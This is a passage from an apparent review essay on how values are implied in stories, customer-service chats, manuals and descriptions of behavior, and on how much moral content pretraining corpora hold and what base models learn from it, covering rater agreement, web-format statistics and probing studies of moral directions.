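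Outdated norms are harder to set aside, because nothing in the story has to mark them as unreal. Frazier and colleagues removed the overtly racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which reduced the number of plots from 1,462 to 900. Zhou and colleagues found that fairy tales have twice as many male characters as female ones, and that women in the tales tend to weep before they marry, whereas men tend to kill. A reader can pick up the idea that women should be tearful and men violent without the narrator stating it. These are implied values too, so a method that detects implied values well will find more of the bad ones as well as the good.

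### How far readers agree

All of this assumes that readers can tell what a story implies. The table shows how closely people agreed in four studies, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hobson and colleagues | Which of three morals fits a text best | 0.01 |
| Mitran and colleagues | How relevant various kinds of conduct are to a main character's actions | 0.44 |
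| Al Nahian and colleagues | Which principles an action in the comic upholds or violates | 0.54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which kinds of morality a reported event involves | 0.67 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, but people seem to agree more about a single act than about a whole story. Even the score of 0.67 overstates agreement, because it covers only the events that both annotators marked and leaves out disagreements over whether an event was moral at all. It comes from the 17 percent of articles that two people annotated separately.

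Morollon Diaz-Faes and colleagues cite low agreement in other studies as a reason to be wary of methods that look for implicit values. Their word counts are easier to repeat, but two researchers who agree that a tale contains the word "mother" nine times may still disagree about whether it presents her as a good mother.

Readers agree more about whom a story favors than about which moral categories it involves. When five students rated the sample of 50 folktales for Mitran and colleagues, the average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.70 for whether a character seemed like a hero or a villain. For the moral foundations, it ranged from 0.37 for purity to 0.59 for care. This supports the premise that text shows which conduct people approve of, since a model can learn whom a story favors without being able to name the foundation involved. But the students were all from North America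 and had training in literary studies, so a wider range of readers might agree less.

Readers often disagree about an act even when they only have to choose between two labels. Five people labeled each event in Frazier and colleagues' test stories as normal or norm-breaking. All five agreed on 445 of the 800 science fiction events, or 56 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected from random answers. For *Plotto*, at least four of the five agreed on 555 of 900 events, or 62 percent, compared with 38 percent expected from random answers. The researchers discarded the remaining events, roughly two fifths of the total, so their results don't show how a classifier handles events that readers disagree about.

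Some of this disagreement may reflect differences between audiences. *Social Story Frames* (2025) accounts for this by describing what many readers in a particular online community would take a story's moral to be. For example, parents on a forum might read the fox and the crow as a warning not to fall for flattery, while salespeople on another might conclude that compliments are an easy way to get what you want.

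## Values carried by service talk, instructions and descriptions of behavior

People who write support messages, manuals and plain reports convey values mostly through how they treat the reader and what they take for granted. Their writing rarely has a villain, or an ending that shows which conduct they favor.

A shop assistant who apologizes for a cracked lamp shows respect by treating the customer as someone the shop can wrong. Explaining truthfully how the lamp broke shows honesty. A refund or repair is fair because the shop then bears a loss that the customer didn't cause. A shop can show one of these values without the others. For example, it might apologize warmly but keep the customer's money, or give a prompt refund while lying about what went wrong.

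### Respect at traffic stops

In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) measured one of these values, respect, in transcripts of 981 traffic stops. The stops took place in Oakland, California, in April 2014 and involved 245 officers. The drivers were Black in 682 stops and white in 299.

Seventy people who weren't told the driver's race read a sample of 414 remarks by officers, along with what the driver had said just before each one. They rated how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was on a scale from 1 to 4, and every remark received at least ten ratings. On average, they rated remarks to Black drivers 0.23 points less respectful than remarks to white drivers.

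The combined ratings were fairly reliable, at 0.73 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Individual raters agreed much less. If averaging ten ratings gives that reliability, the correlation between two single raters is only about 0.2 to 0.5. Readers can evidently find respect in text that has no moral words, but measuring it well takes several readers.

Voigt and colleagues then built a formula that predicts the ratings from the wording. Apologies, thanks, reassurance such as "no problem" and concern such as "drive safe" raise the score. Informal titles such as "my man" and stumbling over words lower it. The formula's scores were as close to the ratings as a typical human rater's. The researchers applied it to all 36,738 usable remarks. White drivers were 57 percent more likely than Black drivers to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61 percent more likely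 than white drivers to hear one from the least respectful tenth. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the severity of the offense and the outcome of the stop. It was already present in the first 5 percent of the encounter, before most drivers had said much.

The formula is partly a word count, because some of its features come from word lists. So counting words can pick up an implied value if researchers choose the words for the setting and check them against readers' ratings. The choice of words matters because a moral dictionary lists words for judging conduct, while a driver hears respect in words like "sorry" and "please".

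Officers spoke slightly more respectfully in stops that ended with a citation, so respectful speech isn't the same as lenient treatment. The transcripts also imply that Black drivers deserve less courtesy, which hardly any officer would state. Voigt and colleagues say the causes of the gap in courtesy are unclear. The gap exists only as a pattern across hundreds of stops, so a reader of a single stop couldn't detect it, but a language model trained on all of them could learn it.

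### Refunds under company policy

Customer service agents usually follow a policy that the customer can't see. *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) collects 10,042 chats in which crowd workers played the agents and customers of an invented online shop. The customers had 55 kinds of request, from recovering a password to returning stained clothes. The agents followed a manual that specified which steps to take and in what order. For example, they could offer a refund only after checking that the purchase was valid.

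A customer service chat shows what the agent does but not the rule behind it. One customer gets a refund and another doesn't, and the text may not show why. A model trained on such chats would have to infer the policy from many decisions, and it might wrongly learn that agents give refunds to whoever complains most.

In one exchange that Chen and colleagues print, the agent tells a customer that there was a mistake with an order, that a second item is already on its way, and that the customer will have to call back and return it. The agent is honest about the mistake but leaves the customer to fix it. Only the customer's reply, "oh you gotta be kidding me!", suggests that this might be unfair. Replies like this are good evidence of a norm because they come from the person who has to deal with the problem.

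The agents in these chats were paid workers playing a role. Those in a hurry often considered only the customer's request and ignored the guidelines. Chen and colleagues therefore paid a $1 bonus, on top of the $1.50 fee, to agents who correctly identified what the customer needed, which made them look up the guidelines. Real agents also work from scripts and for pay, so the apologies in these chats may be no less sincere than theirs.

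### Moral norms and norms of the job

Some jobs discourage people from voicing moral judgments. *Somewhere between evil and normal* examines calls to a child protection helpline, where callers routinely report neglect and abuse but call takers seldom express disapproval or sympathy openly. The study attributes this to the job, which requires call takers to gather information for other services without interrupting the report. They also avoid endorsing one version of events when the facts may be in dispute. They still show traces of a moral reaction, such as a change in tone or a well-timed "tut".

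A coder with only a transcript would probably find little moral sentiment in what call takers say, even though their service exists to protect children. Their restraint is a norm of the role, but it also serves a moral purpose by protecting anyone whom a caller accuses falsely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists moral, social, conventional and organizational norms among the common kinds, and notes that researchers disagree about how to divide them. One way to sort the norms in service talk is to ask whether breaking a norm would still be wrong if the company allowed it, which adapts a question Turiel asked children about teachers.

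| What the agent does | If the company allowed the opposite | Kind of norm |
|---|---|---|
| Checks identity before resetting a password | A stranger could still take over someone's account | Moral |
| Refunds a charge that the company made by mistake | The customer would still be out of pocket through no fault of their own | Moral |
| Sets that refund at $40 | A slightly different amount might be just as fair | Commercial |
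| Refuses a discount of more than 15 percent | Nobody could reasonably object to a bigger discount | Commercial |
| Keeps disapproval out of a helpline call | Some callers might feel better, but the inquiry might suffer | Tied to the role |

A commercial norm can turn into a moral one. A shop may choose to accept returns for 14 days or 30, but once it has advertised 30, an agent who refuses a return on day 20 is breaking a promise.

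The test is less reliable than it looks in the table. In *No Fair!*, 70 percent of four-year-olds' answers were that a moral violation would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it. The figure was 68 percent for unequal sharing and 64 percent for breaking a convention, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Adults presumably distinguish these cases better.

For a model that works as an assistant, the distinction may not matter much from day to day. Huang, Durmus and colleagues found in *Values in the Wild* that the most common values in replies by Anthropic's model Claude were helpfulness and professionalism, and both go with a role. But the distinction does matter for the claim that models learn human values from text. A model that has learned to ask for an order number has learned a procedure, and support chats probably contain far more procedure than acts of honesty or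 fairness.

### What instructions take for granted

An instruction sets a standard for the person who receives it. In *Young Children Understand the Normative Implications of Future-Directed Speech Acts* (Lohse, Gräfenhain and colleagues, 2014), children watched a speaker either tell an actor to do something or predict that the actor would do it. The actor then did something else. From the age of four, children blamed the actor if the speaker had given an instruction, but blamed the speaker if it had been a prediction.

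A manual can therefore contain a norm on every line without a single "should". It also depends on norms that its writers never put down. The manual that Chen and colleagues gave their agents includes a page on customers who believe that the company has added a service to their account without asking. In outline, the agent should:

1. Ask for the customer's full name or account ID, and open the account.
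2. Ask whether the customer heard about the service from an email, a spouse or the news.
3. Check the system to find out whether the company made a mistake.
4. If it didn't, explain the misunderstanding.
5. If it did, remove the service and offer a $40 refund.

The page ends, "If nothing works, just apologize and end the conversation."

The unstated but obvious goal is that customers shouldn't pay for things they didn't order. The writers also rely on any competent agent to know, without being told, not to mock the customer or invent a mistake so that a friend can collect $40.

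The manual also reflects some concern for people outside the conversation. When someone asks for a new password, the agent must first verify the person's identity. This inconveniences honest customers, and it makes sense only if the writers care about an account holder whom a thief may be impersonating.

Other parts of the page are less admirable. To open an account, agents need only a full name, which a stranger could easily supply. If the system shows no mistake, agents must tell customers who heard about the service from a spouse that they "must have misheard". They must tell customers who received an email that it was a scam, even though the agents haven't seen it. These explanations may well be right, but nobody has checked them. A model that learned from this page how to help people could also learn to state guesses as facts.

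Readers also have to judge how strictly to follow each step. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* describes earlier experiments in which children copied a way of making a necklace more faithfully when the wording presented it as a convention than when it presented it as a means to an end. Recipes use the same imperative for washing the board, which is a means to an end, and for serving the children first, which is a custom, so readers can't tell the two apart from the verb form.

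Instructions show concern only for the people their writers care about. A burglar's guide to opening windows also assumes goals and limits. It may advise the reader not to wake the children, but only to keep the burglar from being caught.

### From what people do to what they should do

A description can influence what people do even though it sets no standard by itself. For example, most guests who hear "People here take their shoes off at the door" will take off their shoes.

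*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a system that makes moral judgments. The paper distinguishes describing a belief ("People think abandoning babies is bad") from making a judgment ("abandoning babies is bad"). It adds that the two interact in practice, because people are more likely to say others should avoid an act if they believe most people avoid it.

The word "normal" also mixes what is average with what is ideal, as Bear and Knobe (2017) found in *Normality*. They asked 92 people about 20 matters, such as how much television a person watches in a day. About a third estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. The table shows the mean answers for six of the 20 matters.

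| Matter | Average | Normal | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 3.03 | 2.34 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 8.43 | 2.75 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.81 | 51.97 | 67.67 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.64 | 15.97 | 3.50 |
| Middle school students who are bullied (%) | 27.59 | 27.26 | 2.31 |
| Money cheated on taxes ($) | 604.56 | 636.60 | 136.45 |

For 14 of the 20 matters, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, compared with about seven expected by chance.

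Bear and Knobe also tested whether ideals cause this shift. They invented a hunting tool called a stagnar and showed people 100 stagnars, each with a grade for how well it worked. The researchers varied the average length and the length that earned the best grade. When people adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both lengths influenced the result. People who were asked to show an average stagnar didn't shift toward the best length, so faulty memory alone doesn't explain the effect.

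A writer who calls something normal therefore tends to mix fact with approval, so the word gives readers some indication of which conduct people favor, even in text without moral words. But the experiments show that ideals affect what people call normal, while a reader who infers what people should do from a report of what they do is reasoning in the opposite direction.

Children infer rules from a group's habits, as Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) found in a study of children aged 4 to 13. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that the children heard that a certain kind of music was common in a group, and then disapproved of a member who listened to something else. They explained their disapproval with remarks such as "that's not allowed", although they had heard only about a habit.

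*Rethinking Norm Psychology* also cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries. People tended to find a questionable behavior, such as paying cash to avoid taxes, more justifiable the more common they thought it was. This is weaker evidence, since people who dodge taxes may both excuse the behavior and assume everyone else does it.

### When misconduct is common

If readers treat what is common as acceptable, text full of misconduct could teach them that misconduct is fine. Bear and Knobe warn about this effect in people in their newspaper article *Caught in the normalisation trap*. They accept that anyone can tell the typical from the acceptable with some effort, but think people usually don't make the effort.

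Their own figures show that ideals don't always affect what people call normal. Participants put the normal rate of bullying almost exactly at the average and the normal amount of tax cheating slightly above it, though they surely didn't approve of either. They may have taken "normal" to mean "usual" for these questions. A model that read "bullying is normal at that age" would need other evidence to tell which meaning the writer intended.

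The behavior described in text also differs from the behavior common in life. News and fiction overrepresent harm, and people rarely write about ordinary good conduct, such as waiting their turn at the bakery.

It is uncertain whether language models blend the average with the ideal as people do. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and ideal amounts of various things, then for the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. They interpret this as a bias toward what GPT-4 considers good.

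A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 seems to have given a small number whatever the question, and the ideal was usually lower than the average. Its first number averaged 3.7 for calories eaten in a day and 3.35 for the percentage of students bullied in middle school. A program that always answered 3.3 would have landed on the ideal side for 26 topics, two more than GPT-4 did.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. They told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called glubbing and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each. When they asked for a first number, GPT-4's answer shifted toward the hours with better grades, even though it reported the average accurately when asked. But the prompt also stated whether glubbing was healthy, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can pick up an ideal from plain descriptions.

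Some newer models clearly separate what is likely to happen from what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) presented six models with 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalized group. For example, in a hiring scenario, they asked who was likely to get the interview and, separately, who should get it. They then measured how much more often a model treated the two people equally when asked what should happen than when asked what was likely. A score of zero means the model did so equally often for both questions.

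Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. Both often predicted discrimination without recommending it. GPT-5.5 scored slightly below zero when instructed to pick one person. Without that instruction, it scored close to zero because it often gave an equal verdict to both questions. In the forced choices, all six models also favored whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a bias unrelated to norms.

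These models had all been through post-training, which could explain the separation. People have also written a huge number of explicit arguments against discrimination, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would keep the two questions apart for small matters that people seldom argue about, such as how late a dinner guest may arrive.

### Rules of thumb for everyday situations

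For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected about 104,000 everyday situations and asked crowd workers to write down the norms behind them. Some situations were titles of Reddit posts in which people confess something or ask whether they were in the wrong. Others were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby or sentences from short stories about daily life. For each situation, workers wrote one to five rules of thumb, as if explaining the basics of good behavior to a five-year-old. They produced 292,000 rules in total.

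Some of the situations plainly raise moral questions. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the paper gives rules against injuring people and against stealing, along with "It is OK to want to take revenge." The story sentences are often much more ordinary, such as "They weren't sure either so he started asking friends." One of the five rules for that sentence is "It's okay to be scared when you're not sure what to do", although the sentence doesn't mention fear.

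The number of rules does not measure how many norms the situations contain, because workers had to write at least one rule for each sentence unless they skipped it as too simple or confusing. Hobson and colleagues similarly asked GPT-4 for the moral of every text.

The paper's agreement figures are workers' guesses about what share of people would agree with each rule, from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. They don't measure agreement between workers. To find out how much these guesses varied, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers judge each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers, people with more education and people in Democratic-leaning states expected somewhat more agreement than others did. The differences were small, but they suggest that guesses about other people's norms vary with the guesser's background.

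The 137 workers who made the guesses were also not very diverse. Of these, 89 percent were white and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues present the dataset as a record of norms in English-speaking North America, and a rule about when it is fine not to tip a cashier might puzzle someone from elsewhere.

### Norms that readers bring

Forbes and colleagues write that a situation evokes rules "in the minds of the interpreter". This raises the most serious form of the annotator projection problem. If the rule comes from the annotator's mind, the sentence about asking friends may contain no norm and may only have reminded someone of one. A count of implied values would then measure how readily readers moralize, not what the text could teach.

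Later work with the same dataset gives this worry some support. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many of the Reddit situations had only a few rules, most of which supported just one side. The researchers supplied the other side by replacing judgments such as "it is okay" with their opposites. One situation is "Asking someone at the gym to stop talking to me", and a reader could defend either verdict on it as written.

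Projected norms can also spread from one dataset to another. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the datasets used to test models' moral judgments and finds that new ones rely too heavily on earlier ones and so repeat their shortcomings. A norm that one worker read into a sentence in 2020 could become the correct answer in a test years later.

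The objection is much stronger for some texts than for others. The customer who wrote "oh you gotta be kidding me!" complained in the chat itself, so a reader doesn't have to supply the complaint. An officer who says "drive safe" expresses concern whatever the reader believes. The sentence about asking friends contains no such complaint or expression of concern, and neither does a bare report that someone drove a colleague home.

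A defender of implied values can reply that a language model can interpret Dana's drive using norms it has already learned from countless thank-you notes, complaints and advice columns, just as a crowd worker uses norms learned from life. Forbes and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to write rules for new situations, and their results fit this reply. People rated the relevance of the model's rules from 1 to 3. The average was 2.53 with pretraining but only 1.37 without it, barely above the 1.25 for rules picked at random. Pretraining clearly supplied something that the rules alone did not, but much of it may have been a general grasp of English, since a model that can't understand a situation can't write a relevant rule for it.

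The reply assumes that some of the other text conveys norms even to a reader who has none. A model can't acquire all its norms by reading them into documents, because it needs some norms to do that. It could get its first norms from stated judgments, or from reactions and consequences described in the text. People learn theirs before they can read, by being scolded, thanked and left out of games.

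It also depends on the model having roughly the same norms as human readers and using them when it trains on plain text. Neither is guaranteed, since a model may learn to predict that someone who misses a bus gets a lift home without drawing on any idea that the lift was kind.

Even if all this holds, a description that a model can interpret only by using norms learned elsewhere isn't independent evidence for those norms. It can still give the model practice in applying kindness to everyday situations, such as a late bus or a new colleague. But counting each such description as another statement that kindness is good would overestimate how much moral teaching the text contains.

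## What pretraining text contains and what base models learn from it

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, which are automated collections of web pages. How often stories, recipes or apologies appear in the training data depends on what people publish online and which pages developers keep.

### Kinds of text on the web

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text by topic and format. They took the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed duplicates and obvious junk before sorting it. They had language models label about a million pages, trained a much smaller classifier on those labels, and ran it on the whole corpus.

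The table shows how common some formats are, both in the whole corpus and among the pages that two quality filters rank highest. The FineWeb-Edu filter gives high scores to educational pages, and the DCLM filter to pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Whole corpus | Top FineWeb-Edu pages | Top DCLM pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
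| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Creative writing, which includes poems and song lyrics as well as fiction, makes up only 1.9 percent of the corpus. Its share depends heavily on the filter, since the DCLM selection has about four times as much of it as the FineWeb-Edu selection. Neither filter targets values, but choosing between them changes which values appear in the training text.

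The customer support category covers pages that organizations publish for the general public, such as troubleshooting guides, rather than chats like the one about the cracked lamp. Companies rarely publish their service chats, so a web crawl probably contains few of them. It does contain customers' accounts of how a shop treated them, mostly in reviews and comments. A customer who writes "They refunded me the same day" reports what the shop did and implies approval. The FineWeb-Edu filter cuts the share of reviews by about 90%.

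These labels are less certain for small categories. On pages where the largest language model was confident of the format, the classifier agreed with it about 92 percent of the time overall, but only about 80 percent for the format with the lowest agreement. A few mislabeled blog posts could noticeably change the share of a format as rare as customer support. The labels also don't show whether a page conveys any values, since a personal blog may describe a family quarrel or list camera settings.

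### Narrative in the Dolma corpus

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured how story-like pretraining text is. Their dataset, NarraDolma, scores about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens, on 12 features. These include focalization (the degree to which readers see events through a particular character's eyes), conflict, changes in a character's condition, sensory detail and the number of events. The researchers annotated 400 passages by hand to check a language model's labels, then trained smaller classifiers on the model's labels.

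Reddit posts and the old books in Project Gutenberg scored high on focalization and conflict but lower on placing events in a particular time. Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on focalization. Tutorials scored high on concreteness and low on most other features.

Much of the narrative in a corpus may therefore come from people describing their own lives. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, blogs, comments and reviews make up 33 percent of the text, and creative writing makes up 1.9 percent. But not all of that 33 percent is narrative. Documents in the same format varied almost as much as documents in the whole sample, so many blogs may tell no story even though the average for blogs is high.

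The scores can't show how much of Dolma is narrative, because Johnson and colleagues drew about three quarters of the passages from those that another classifier had already judged to be narrative. They warn that absolute rates don't carry over to the full corpus, though comparisons between sources and formats are still informative. Even with narrative oversampled, most scores for characters' perspectives, emotions and conflicts were near the bottom of a five-point scale.

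None of the 12 features measures whether a text presents its events as good or bad. A swindler's boast and a victim's complaint could have identical scores for focalization and conflict. The passages are also short, so a deed and its consequences can fall in different passages. The first three sentences of the story about Tomas contain his lie and the missing plate, while his confession and the third plate come later. The researchers averaged the scores of each document's passages, but averaging can't restore the connection between a deed and its consequences.

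### Toxic, political and moral content

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how much of a pretraining corpus is moral or norm-laden, though one may exist. The closest well-documented studies measure narrower kinds of content.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful pages by having GPT-4 Omni label a million pages from each of three datasets. They distinguished toxic pages, which promote something harmful, from topical pages, which discuss it neutrally or critically. For example, a page that romanticizes suicide is toxic, and a page about preventing suicide is topical.

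| Dataset | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb, another filtered version | 3.9% | 10.6% |

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual. In both filtered datasets, topical pages, which report or criticize harm, outnumbered toxic pages, which promote it, by about three to one. This ratio affects what a corpus shows about which conduct people approve of, because topical pages are more likely than toxic ones to indicate disapproval of harm.

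The toxic share is still a poor measure of bad values. For example, a cheerful guide to wearing customers down until they stop asking for refunds would probably count as safe. The method's error rates are also uncertain. In a test on 491 hand-labeled pages, 87 percent of the pages it labeled toxic were toxic, and it found 79 percent of the toxic pages. But the researchers chose these pages to represent every kind of harm, so the method's precision on ordinary web pages could be quite different.

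Political content is closer to moral content, since political arguments often state what people owe each other. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied several models, including OLMo-2, whose developers released its training data. In a sample of about 300,000 documents from OLMo-2's pretraining corpus, a language model classified 4.2 percent as left-leaning and 1.5 percent as right-leaning. In a test on news articles, the classifier mislabeled 14.1 percent of neutral articles as left-leaning. Its error rate must be lower on the corpus, where it labeled only 4.2 percent of all documents left-leaning, but we don't know how many of those labels are wrong.

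Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions that documents took on eight policy issues with the positions that models took, and found an average correlation of 0.87. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the documents caused the models' positions. The three pretraining corpora they studied had almost identical political profiles, with correlations of 0.99 between OLMo-2's corpus and the other two, so the comparison can't show whether different text would have produced different opinions.

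### Share and amount

As in the earlier example of a ten-trillion-word corpus, a small share can still be a lot of text. Atari and colleagues' estimate for Facebook was that 2.2 percent of posts had moral content. If the same share of Dolma's 3 trillion tokens were moral, the corpus would contain

0.022 × 3,000,000,000,000 = 66,000,000,000

or 66 billion tokens of moral text. This calculation is only illustrative. Facebook users write to people they know, while much of the web consists of product pages, news and lists of links. The 2.2 percent is also a share of posts, and a share of posts can't simply become a share of tokens. A long web page may contain a single moral sentence, and counting the whole page would greatly exaggerate the amount.

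Even if the rate were ten times lower, the amount would still be large, at 6.6 billion tokens. If Dolma had the same mix of formats as the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, it would contain about 57 billion tokens of creative writing and 24 billion of customer support pages.

But much of this material may be repetitive. Suppose the 66 billion tokens consist of 660 million passages of 100 tokens each. A situation that comes up in one of every million passages would have about 660 examples. A situation that comes up in one of every billion would have only a 48 percent chance of appearing at all. Doubling the corpus would add another 660 examples of the first situation, which are probably unnecessary, and raise the second situation's chance of appearing to 73 percent.

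Removing duplicates only partly solves this problem. It eliminates exact copies of a recipe, but not a thousand recipes with the instruction to wash the board worded slightly differently in each. Pretraining data may also include plenty of text on a general theme but little about the particular case someone asks about. In Ceron and colleagues' results for foreign policy, for example, the pretraining documents tended to oppose an open foreign policy, while the models tended to support it. The researchers suggest this is because the documents dealt mainly with wars, US trade and similar subjects, whereas the questions were mostly about the European Union.

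Coverage varies between languages too. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on dilemmas that people had judged in their own languages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the majority's judgments, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of the gap may arise because the models are weaker in Arabic and Hindi generally. But the gap also suggests that models don't apply norms learned from English text equally well in every language.

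To measure coverage, researchers would need a list of situations a model is likely to face and a way to find text about each one without relying on moral words.

### Moral directions inside base models

Some researchers look inside base models to find out what they learned from a corpus, because even a complete inventory of the corpus wouldn't show this. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. A direction is a particular way of changing these numbers, and researchers can measure how far a text's representation lies along it.

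Schramowski and colleagues (2021) started this line of work in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* by finding a direction in BERT that scores actions from -1 (things people shouldn't do) to 1 (things they should). *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) applied the same approach to multilingual models because their word predictions didn't reflect moral values well.

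Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate direction for each of the five moral foundations. They studied seven base models and the post-trained version of each. The method has four steps:

1. Collect about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number about breaches of social convention.
2. Record the model's internal numbers at the end of each scenario.
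3. Subtract the average for the contrasting scenarios from the average for one foundation. The difference is that foundation's direction.
4. Measure how well the direction separates the Reddit comments that Trager and colleagues' annotators had labeled with that foundation from a comparison group.

The direction separated the two groups to some extent in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations. The groups were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.69, which is fairly weak given that guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression did better in the Mformer study, but it learned from labeled texts.

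Yu and colleagues also reported each result at the layer with the greatest separation, which makes the directions look somewhat better than they would at a layer chosen in advance. But they derived the directions from scenarios and tested them on Reddit comments, so a direction that works on both is unlikely to reflect only the style of the scenarios. It could still partly reflect subject matter if, for example, the scenarios and comments about authority both mention bosses and parents.

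The directions already existed before post-training, which is good evidence that some moral distinctions come from pretraining. Post-training did change them, making care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing a model's internal numbers along a foundation's direction shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire accordingly in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The directions therefore influence what models write about morality, but questionnaire answers can't establish whether a model holds a value or only has information about it.

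### Features that track the word "morally"

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the parts of a model that seem moral respond to moral content, to evaluation in general or merely to moral words. They tested 14 models, half of them base models, on 227 pairs of phrases. In one pair, a person comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs concern prudence, etiquette, craftsmanship or evidence, such as verifying a surprising statistic before citing it or just trusting it. The models completed each phrase with and without the word "morally" at the end.

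Liga and colleagues first examined features, which are patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal numbers. In one small Llama model, they found 91 features that responded more to moral prompts than to neutral ones. They then swapped the last words of the prompts.

| Prompt | Last word | Average response of the 91 features |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
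| Neutral | A neutral word | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

These features mostly detect the word "morally". A researcher who relied on them would be examining the model instead of the text, but would still miss values implied without moral vocabulary, as a moral dictionary does.

The results for attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, were more encouraging. In each model, the researchers identified ten heads that strongly affected answers to moral questions. These heads contributed about equally to moral judgments and to judgments of prudence, etiquette, craftsmanship and evidence, and they still mattered when the prompt didn't contain "morally". Removing them reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent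 for removing ten random heads.

The models thus seem to use much of the same machinery to judge a theft, a rude remark and a careless shortcut. After seeing a few examples, though, they still identified the kind of standard involved 81 to 92 percent of the time. The heads' contributions followed similar patterns in base and post-trained versions of the same model, which suggests that most of this machinery develops before post-training.

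The shared heads may help a model learn implied values. A model could learn from recipes and repair guides how people distinguish good work from bad, and use some of that when judging how people treat each other. But Liga and colleagues didn't trace the heads to any particular kind of training text, so this is only a possibility.

### Eliciting moral judgments from base models

Asking a base model a moral question often gives a poor answer, because the model hasn't learned to act as someone who answers questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to bring out what four base models know without giving them any correct answers. They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, which labels a whole set of claims true or false:

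1. A program gives random labels to a few claims.
2. It chooses another claim and uses the base model to find the label that best fits the claims already labeled.
3. It removes contradictions, such as labels that make both "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A" true.
4. It keeps the change if the labels, taken together, become easier for the model to predict from one another and contain fewer contradictions. It sometimes keeps a change that makes things worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

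The program repeats the last three steps many times, which should produce a set of labels that follows a single concept the model already has.

Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of judgments used to train Delphi. ICM labeled at least 81 percent of them correctly with every model. When prompted directly, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B labeled about 75 percent correctly. The table shows some of the ETHICS results.

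| Question type | Model | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgments | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday moral judgments | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and fairness | Llama-3.1-8B | About 58% | About 80% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

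ICM also did better than the chat versions of the models, even when the chat versions had seen many labeled examples. ICM uses no human labels, so these results support the claim that pretraining teaches models a lot about which acts people consider wrong. They also show that a base model can know much more than a low score on direct questions suggests.

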